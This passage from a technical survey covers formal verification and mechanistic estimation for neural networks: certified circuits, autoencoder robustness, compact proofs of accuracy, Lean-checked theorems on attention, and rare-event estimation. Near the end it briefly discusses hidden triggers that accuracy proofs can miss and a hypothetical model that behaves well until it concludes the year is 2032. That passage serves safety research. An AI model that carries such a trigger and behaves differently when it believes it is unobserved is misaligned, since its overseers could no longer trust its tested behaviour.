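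Under the same conditions, *blocking sets* give a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal always breaks the match. Every valid circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest selection that does this. On the digit network, some circuits from the one-part-at-a-time search met this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit satisfies the requirements.

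*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method repeats the search after randomly deleting examples and abstains on components where the result isn't stable. This guarantee doesn't limit how much the circuit can differ from the network on new inputs.

### Replacement models under paraphrase

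Large language models are too big for these circuit searches, so researchers often read features from a replacement model, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. Ladner and Althoff ask how robust these replacement models are to small changes in the input. They studied models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

For each sentence, they built a box around the activations of a chosen word under sampled rewordings, then searched the box for the vector that changed the 20 strongest features most. The table gives the average overlap across layers, measured as the number of features in both sets of 20 divided by the number in either set:

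| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewording | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means about 5. These numbers describe vectors in the box, which needn't come from any sentence. The paper's main example describes biology features disappearing from a request to "culture a sample" after a change of wording such as "someone" to "somebody". According to the appendix, a gradient search inside the box found the vector that removes those features, so the example doesn't establish that the reworded sentence removes them.

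A high overlap isn't enough either, because a replacement model whose features never change would score perfectly whatever the original computes, as Ladner and Althoff note. They therefore also bound the largest error in any entry of the replacement's output over the whole box. Their verifier encloses the original layer and its replacement in linear formulas and subtracts one from the other, which cancels much of what they share. An adversarial search gives a lower bound on this largest error.

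For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified error was typically below 1, about as large as the change that rewording caused in the model's own activations. For Llama's autoencoder at layer 1, the median error was between 0.055 (found by the search) and 0.225 (certified) with one synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 with full rewording. In all five families, the errors grew in later layers. The search also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth.

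Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error region that the verifier computes. The median certified error fell by about 90% and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but reconstruction of ordinary sentences became slightly worse. The remaining error was still large, with a median of about 50 for boxes that typically extend only 0.7 from their centre in each direction, and a quarter of the test sentences had certified errors above 870. On much smaller boxes, with a radius of 0.01, retraining raised the median certified error from 11 to 30.

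It also did little to stabilise the features. The verifier could prove that 2 or 3 of the top 20 stayed in the top 20 throughout the box, but could not prove it for the rest. It counts a feature as safe only if fewer than 20 others could score as high as that feature's lowest value. Those others may not be able to reach their highest values at the same point in the box, so more features may stay in the top 20 than the verifier can prove.

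Some of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. When a model computes something different, a faithful replacement should show different features, so we can't determine from low overlap how much of the change the replacement causes.

The certificates also cover only the boxes, which may miss rewordings outside the sample. A limit on the error at layer 6 doesn't limit the error in GPT-2's answers until we account for the remaining layers, where the constants in the sum may multiply the error many times over.

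*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) avoids this multiplication by measuring the final loss, but its guarantee covers only the average loss. The method replaces one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the rest of the model as usual. With high probability over the choice of test texts, the original model's expected loss is at most the sum of three measured quantities and a margin for sampling error. The three quantities are the loss of a version restricted to a fixed pool of features, the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, and a penalty for texts that need features outside the pool.

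The resulting limits beat uniform guessing for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, with a loss of 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss. They intend their limit to show whether the autoencoder preserves enough information to support any limit on that loss.

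In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, mainly because the reconstruction was more accurate there and the rest of the model amplified reconstruction errors less. By contrast, the worst-case errors that Ladner and Althoff bounded in their models grew in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer affected the certified loss much less.

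## Can a mechanism found in the weights be turned into a proof?

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound a network one operation at a time, without using any explanation of how the network solves its task. A person who has worked out such an explanation can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Gross and colleagues tried this on their small transformer that outputs the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They used the resulting *compact proofs* to guarantee the model's accuracy and to measure how good an explanation of the model is.

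### A program and an argument

A compact proof consists of a program C that takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. True accuracy here is the share of all 64⁴ input sequences that the network gets right. Running C on a trained network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Because the argument covers all weights, a mistaken explanation of the network can make the bound low but not false.

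Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, C, because the argument is short by comparison. They measure the proof's tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

Some proofs require no understanding of the network. C can return 0 as a lower bound on accuracy without looking at the weights, or it can run the network on every sequence and return the exact accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Filan (2025), Gross points out that a straight line connects these extremes, since running half the sequences can prove an accuracy of up to 50% with half the work. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that gives a higher bound than this line for the same amount of work.

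### Attending to the largest integer and copying it

Gross and colleagues read the mechanism from an attention head's two tables, the QK circuit (where the head attends) and the OV circuit (what it copies). They interpreted one model in detail, then checked the same statistics on all 151 models.

The QK table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the table is nearly rank one, the product of one column and one row. The column is almost constant, so the final token, from which the model makes its prediction, hardly affects the attention pattern. The row rises with the size of the token being attended to, by about 1.24 per step, so after softmax each integer gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it.

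In the OV table, the diagonal entries are about 22 higher than the others on average, so attending to 50, for example, raises the score for 50 far more than any other score. The pattern fails for integers below about 7, but the largest integer is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

These averages show which inputs are difficult. In (50, 20, 30, 10), the 50 gets practically all the attention. In (50, 49, 49, 49), the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, and the three 49s share the rest. The score for 50 then exceeds the score for 49 by only about 1.5. The direct path from the final token contributes numbers with a typical size of 2.5, so it could reverse the result.

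### Checking a quarter of a million cases instead of 16.8 million

The explanation makes it possible to combine sequences. Fix the largest token M, the final token q and one wrong answer. For each token a, let w_a be the exponential of its attention score. Let g_a be how much attending to a favours the wrong answer over M, including the contribution of the direct path. If we ignore the small effects of position, the wrong answer beats M on the sequence (M, a, b, q) exactly when

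w_M·g_M + w_a·g_a + w_b·g_b + w_q·g_q

is positive. (We can drop softmax's denominator because it is positive and doesn't change the sign.) This sum is the average of the sums for (M, a, a, q) and (M, b, b, q). If the wrong answer loses on both of those, it also loses on (M, a, b, q).

So it is enough to check *pure sequences*, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the final one and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and the proof assumes the worst token order for each. If the model passes on every pure sequence built from a given sequence's tokens, with the same largest and final tokens, it must be right on that sequence too.

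This *cubic proof* guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, against a true accuracy of 99.92%. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, while running the network on every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷, roughly four million times as many. Gross says in the interview that this step needs only one insight, which is that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

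The proof saves more computation over running every input as the inputs get longer. There are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 integers, far too many to run. The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the square of the sequence length, so it would rise about 25-fold from 4 integers to 20, although the bound might be looser.

### Shorter proofs and lower bounds

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every combination of three tokens. Tokens far below the largest one get almost no attention, so the proof groups them and assumes that attending to any of them does as much damage as attending to the worst. For the direct path, it also assumes the worst contribution over all possible final tokens.

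When an explanation ignores parts of a network, a proof based on it has to set those parts to the values that most reduce the model's performance. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. A proof can't rely on an ordinary ablation, which replaces the ignored parts with zeros or averages and tests whether the network still works. In one such test, they set the effect of position on attention to zero, and average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

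Adding up each term's separate worst case can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose two terms both depend on the same token y, which has two possible values. The terms are 10 and 0 for one value, and 0 and 10 for the other. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0 because they occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the part of one term that depends only on y into the other before taking minimums. In this example, that gives the exact minimum of 10. In their proofs, it raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

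They built 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, separate minimums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
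| Quadratic for attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last proofs don't save any operations on a model this small, but their operation count grows more slowly with vocabulary size and vector width. A guarantee of 0.0003% covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose QK table was closer to rank one, even among proofs of the same length. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one explained 41% of the variation in tightness. So the tightness of a bound is partial evidence of how well the explanation fits the weights.

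### Why small leftovers ruin short proofs

Subtracting the rank-one part of the QK table leaves a remainder that looks almost like random noise, and Gross thinks deleting this remainder would slightly improve the model. Proving that the remainder is harmless is much harder, especially without multiplying out the four matrices that produce the table.

Suppose we know only that the unexplained part of each matrix has entries of size ε. The vectors inside the model have 32 numbers, so each entry in the product of the four unexplained parts is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size ε⁴. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 181ε⁴. If we know nothing about the signs, we have to allow for 32,768ε⁴, which is about 181 times as much.

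Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each matrix separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up through a network's layers.

Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem here, and it would be computationally feasible even for much bigger models. But Gross tells Filan that this stops working once there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, because the proof must then consider all the ways they could interact, which takes about as much work as running the model on every input. One project he was advising tried to fine-tune networks to suppress the noise, but training can't just remove the noise that comes from parts of the network that are useful on other inputs.

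### What a proved accuracy guarantees

The cubic proof covers all sequences of four tokens and weights them equally. With a bound of 95.3%, the model may be wrong on up to about 790,000 sequences. Even at the exact figure of 99.92%, the average model fails on about 13,000. A proof of accuracy is therefore compatible with a hidden trigger, as long as the trigger affects few enough sequences.

The calculation behind the bound establishes more than average accuracy, because it counts a sequence only after proving that the model gets it right. It therefore guarantees a correct answer on every sequence it counts, but it gives no guarantee for any particular sequence among the others.

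Gross argues that the same method suits claims about rare disasters, because it divides the inputs into cases and bounds the worst result in each. We can then give a dangerous case more weight, or require every case to pass. He concedes that the bounds might be much worse. None of the proofs above shows that any of the 151 models is right on every input, and most of those models probably aren't.

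### Modular addition as numerical integration

The four-integer model has no feed-forward layer, so its only nonlinear function is softmax. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, extended the approach to a ReLU layer. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The attention shares were fixed, so the important nonlinear computation happened in the 512 ReLU neurons.

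Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number a as the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, for a few frequencies k. They had also found that the ReLU layer turns angles of k(a + b)/2 into angles of k(a + b), but had checked this only by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out from the weights how the layer does this.

Each neuron i has its own angle φᵢ. Up to scaling, it computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) and adds this number to the score of each answer c with weight cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle, and the φᵢ are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The area is

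∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. To see why, shift φ by k(a + b)/2. Shifting doesn't affect an integral over the full circle, and it moves a, b and c out of the integral into the factor cos(k(a + b − c)). What remains is the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which is ⅔. The result is largest when c is the right answer.

The proof splits ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. The first half is linear and easy to summarise. For the second, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a neuron's rectangle is wrong by at most 2r at a distance r from the neuron's angle. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons and gives a bound on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. A second term covers the small differences between the output angles and 2φᵢ.

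In the model they studied most closely, the upper limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70 for its four frequencies. The real error, found by running every input, was between 0.03 and 0.05. A relative error of 1 would mean that the integral explained none of the layer's output, so the limit does show that the integral explains some of the output. But the limit is more than ten times the real error, partly because it ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Yip and colleagues do not derive an accuracy from the limit, and errors as large as it allows could easily change an answer.

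The mechanism didn't appear in all of the 150 other models trained. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. The integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models, and in those cases the median bound on the relative error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

The integral also leaves out part of the mechanism. The layer's output contains a factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs (a, b) and would give all the answers nearly the same score. The neurons compensate with a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer in exactly those cases.

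### Ranking rival explanations by the proofs they yield

Proofs are a useful test when researchers disagree about how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with such a case. Two research groups had studied the same kind of small network, trained to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects), and had published incompatible explanations. One group concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies them, while the other concluded that each neuron responds to sets of permutations, such as all those that move object 1 to position 3.

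*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third explanation. For permutations of five objects, the network typically uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and reordering the objects reorders the vectors in the same way. Each ordered pair of vectors has its own neuron, so there are 25 of these neurons. For inputs x and y, the score for an answer z then depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct.

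Their proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this distance.

In the idealised network, the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, because the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Running the network on one pair is therefore enough to check step 2 for all 120² = 14,400 pairs. This uses the equivariance described in an earlier section, but here the network learned it in training.

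Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, 100%. The proof from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4% on accuracy. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The explanation based on sets of permutations gave a bound of 0% for every network. They also could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation, because it didn't specify what the ReLUs compute.

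In many of the networks where the new explanation gave a bound of 0%, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, or a vector that should have been the same for all pairs varied. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55% of networks with neither defect.

A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is for it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for the rival explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But the usual experimental tests, which had seemed to support that explanation, gave similar results on a network for which it couldn't be true.

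Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and conclude that compact proofs are promising. Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs. Gross argues that if AI systems start to write explanations of neural networks, researchers will need a way to grade them that is hard to game, and that the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound would provide one.

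### From toy tasks to language models

In early 2025, Gross was trying to use *crosscoders* to adapt the method to language models. Crosscoders are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once. The plan was to compute the loss that the crosscoder's features imply, then bound how far it could be from the real model's loss. To avoid running every text through the model, the proof would involve running each feature through separately and checking how strongly pairs of features interact. Gross expected the bounds to be "almost certainly" vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts. The immediate aim was to use the interaction terms to find where a crosscoder's description of the model is incomplete.

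Somani (2026, *Towards Verifiable Transformers*) changes the model to get complete proofs for the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with piecewise linear functions in place of softmax and GELU, removed its normalisation, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose positions by explicit rules. Before the heads were replaced, the model's loss was about 0.07 higher than that of an ordinary model trained in the same way.

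The final circuit has three connections, running from the embedding through the first feed-forward layer and one program to the output. Exact arithmetic confirmed that it gives the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on those prompts would have shown nearly as much, but the proof also covers a continuous range of small changes to the final vector on each prompt. Suppose the right answer leads a rival by m, and their output weights are the vectors u and v. Changing every entry of the final vector by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of u − v, so the right answer stays ahead if m is larger than that. On every prompt, the output stays right for changes of up to about 0.015 in each entry.

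This proves that the modified circuit is correct on each listed prompt, which is stronger than an average accuracy, but it covers only the choice between two tokens, not the whole vocabulary. Somani stresses that the result doesn't apply to the original model. In earlier experiments on a model with about 8,000 weights, retraining after a program replaced a head let the network bypass the program, so Somani froze everything except the weights that pass on the program's output. On a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

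### Machine-checked theorems about attention

Gross and colleagues wrote their general arguments on paper, although Gross says a proof assistant could check them. In 2026, several groups used Lean to check theorems about attention that hold for every setting of the weights. These theorems therefore apply to a trained network without any analysis of what it learned.

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) ask how many heads a one-layer, attention-only transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. The network outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of the entries in the final token's output vector exceeds a threshold. The final token is the same for every input.

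Their main step is to show that a head is simpler than it looks on such inputs. The exponential of the attention score for bit xᵢ has the form ρ·αˣⁱ. Since xᵢ is either 0 or 1, this equals ρ·(1 + (α − 1)xᵢ), which is linear in xᵢ. The same trick works for the weighted values, so each head contributes a fraction

(A·x + b)/(C·x + d)

with a positive denominator. With H heads, we can multiply the total score by all the denominators without changing its sign, and the result is a polynomial of degree at most H.

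*Parity*, whether the number of ones in an input is odd, changes each time that number rises by one, so it changes n times over n-bit inputs. A polynomial that follows all n changes must have degree at least n, so the model needs at least n heads, and Viswanathan and colleagues prove that n are enough. An eight-head model of this kind must therefore give a wrong answer on at least one of the 512 possible nine-bit inputs, however it is trained. This refutes the claim that such a model computes parity correctly on every nine-bit input without running the network, but it doesn't identify an input where the model fails.

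A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived the main theorems in about 9.5 hours, and all the results have Lean proofs. The researchers specified the problem and reviewed the theorems.

*Sightline* (2026) formalises theorems about stacks of attention layers in 2,266 lines of Lean. One theorem implies that if no route leads from an input to an output, the output's slope with respect to that input is zero. Writing the proofs in Lean sharpened four of the original statements. For example, an assumption about random tie-breaking proved unnecessary in one, and another required the top token to be unique.

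A machine-checked theorem gives a certificate for a particular network only if the numbers put into it are also proved. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) uses Lean to prove how errors from compressed weight matrices add up across layers, as in the sum of layer errors in the previous section. The error limit for each matrix holds for any input, but the totals for models with up to 7 billion weights use growth factors measured on sample inputs. These totals range from about 1 to 17, and the paper describes them as an empirical diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee.

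## What can weights establish about averages and rare events?

A network's average output is easier to estimate than its worst case is to prove, because the small errors that ruin worst-case proofs mostly cancel over many inputs. The Alignment Research Center works on estimating this average from the weights, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

The probability of a rare catastrophe can be written as an average. If a second program, a catastrophe detector, outputs 1 when the network's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, its average output over the input distribution is the probability of catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* suggests training a model to lower this probability while adjusting the input distribution to raise it. Random sampling is too slow for this training if catastrophes are rare.

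### Deducing an average

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million runs, or fewer if we can also work out from the weights how often each condition holds.

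The estimate is so low only because the three conditions are assumed to be independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than estimated.

An estimate is *mechanistic* if it follows deductively from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition, but its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers single neurons as well as whole networks. For example, suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over all 20-bit inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would have to be 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, because there is no reason yet to think the other million inputs behave the same way. By this standard, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is only partly mechanistic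 if it involves sampling the three conditions.

### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well with the same computation. Write ε² for 1/N, M for the architecture and θ for the weights. In the first version, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, such that for every ε:

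1. G takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

This version fails because π can simply contain the answer, which is a single number for G to copy out. The repaired version splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average over x when c is random. The second condition becomes

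E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many to list in π.

The Alignment Research Center's intuition for this principle is that if a circuit's behaviour differs from a simple estimate by too much to be chance, the difference must have a cause in the circuit, which π can point out. Suppose a circuit answers yes or no on 100-bit inputs, and a simple argument suggests that it answers yes half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Ten thousand samples have a typical error of half a percentage point, so they can detect the gap. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to answer yes on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given that hint, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes 50% for the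 rest. This is only a little better than sampling, which is why the principle requires the estimator only to match sampling.

The Center's researchers also made a conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle. The squared error of sampling shrinks like 1/N in the number of samples N, so its total over all N is infinite, like the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always improves on sampling by enough to make this total finite. They liked this property because it is completely formal, whereas "mechanistic" is not. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and the researchers verified in Lean. The stronger conjecture is therefore very likely false. Hilton and colleagues don't think the counterexample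 affects the matching sampling principle, which also remains unproved.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

For polynomial networks, the formula behind Gaussian tensor similarity gives exact averages over bell-curve inputs. For deep ReLU networks, the leading mechanistic method is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution: the first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the third measures lopsidedness. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero.

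The mean, covariance and third cumulants of a layer's inputs can be carried exactly through the matrix multiplication, but the activation functions require approximation. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying by W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, and third cumulants transform similarly, with three copies of W.

The toy network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how this goes wrong and how to improve it. When its inputs are independent standard Gaussians and its output passes through one more ReLU, the extra ReLU changes nothing because the output is never negative. The true mean is therefore still 2/√π, or about 1.128.

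1. The two hidden sums have mean 0, variance 2 and covariance 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.
2. After the ReLUs, each neuron has mean 0.564 and variance 1 − 1/π, or 0.682.
3. Adding the neurons gives mean 1.128 and variance 1.363.
4. If we treat this sum as a bell curve, the mean after the last ReLU comes out as 1.232. That is too high, because 17% of the assumed curve lies below zero, where the real output never goes, and the ReLU moves that part up to zero.
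5. The sum's third cumulant is 1.847. At this mean and variance, the ReLU's third-order coefficient is −0.177, so the correction is 1.847/6 × (−0.177) = −0.055. The estimate drops to 1.178, which halves the error.

In larger networks, the hidden sums are usually correlated. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ follow a joint bell curve and φ is the activation function, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!)·aₖ(i)·aₖ(j)·Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

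where aₖ(i) is the order-k coefficient of φ at neuron i's mean and variance. In a random network of width n, two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the first few terms are enough. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues, the Center's researchers who developed the 2026 version of the method, handle those terms separately. When they left out this step and one related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

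### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for random networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, independent Gaussian weights and a target error that is small enough relative to the width.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and measures error against a reference of about 17 billion samples per network. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The paper also notes that the unoptimised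 code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, which made the average a probability. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,700. With the same computation, their method had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

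These tests used only networks with random weights, but the networks people want to certify are trained. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. The Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation π after each step of training to specify which cumulants the estimator should keep.

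### A contest that sampling led

Depth is a problem even for random networks. In 2026 the Center and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public challenge to write programs that estimate the average output of each final-layer neuron within a fixed budget of operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms not to sample at all.

Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the write-ups, many entrants replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions, which cut the squared error by more than half, and skipped neurons that never switched on. The strongest cumulant-style entry in the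 survey had half the error of the standard method with fourth-order cumulants, but about eight times the error of the best evenly spread inputs. However, it used only about 0.5 billion counted operations, against roughly 180 billion for one of the leading sampling entries, so the contest is better evidence about large budgets than small ones.

One team also combined the two approaches. It propagated cumulants through the first nine layers, compared the result with its samples there, and used the discrepancy to correct the final average, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

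For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to help cumulant methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error when using cumulants up to order K grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. It was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks where their method easily beat sampling.

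### Small trained networks

The strongest evidence against optimism comes from tiny trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. The most studied are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at each step to update a small set of hidden neurons.

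| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest model, the gap between the two output scores is a linear function on each of six wedges of the plane. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the coefficients show that the model is always right. In the other two, it would always be right if the two inputs had exactly equal coefficients, but they are equal only to within one part in 2,048. This shifts the decision boundary by a small angle, which gives an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000. Measuring that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

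The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach is impractical for the 432-weight model. The researchers found that several of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model are densely connected, and nobody has accounted for the errors in the approximate description. The Alignment Research Center has made the missing estimate a public challenge, and would consider matching sampling on most of its larger models a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match because 10,000 runs can measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

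The evidence from small language models is mixed too. *Low probability estimation* describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was that a particular token, such as "tree", got the highest score. The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the model's internals split each final hidden vector into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this.

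### What an estimate leaves open

Suppose an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability of catastrophic failure on random 100-bit inputs is exactly right. There are about 10³⁰ such inputs, so the network still fails catastrophically on about a trillion of them. The average doesn't identify these inputs or limit how badly the network behaves on any one of them. If a domain is finite and its inputs are equally likely, a failure probability below one divided by the number of inputs must be zero. But using this to certify that no input fails would require a proved upper limit on the probability, and these methods only give estimates.

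The estimated probability also applies only to the input distribution used to compute it. Hilton's example in *Low probability estimation* is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Writing a convincing newspaper from 2032 is hard, so Hilton proposes randomising details such as the president's name and estimating how often the model would be convinced. The estimator could then detect the danger without anyone finding a convincing newspaper, which testing would require. But if the model makes three independent checks that each pass once in a million random newspapers, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸, while on real newspapers in 2032 the probability could be close to 1. Estimating the probability on real inputs is also difficult, because people usually have many examples but no formula for the distribution they come from. The Alignment Research Center lists this among the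 problems it still has to solve.

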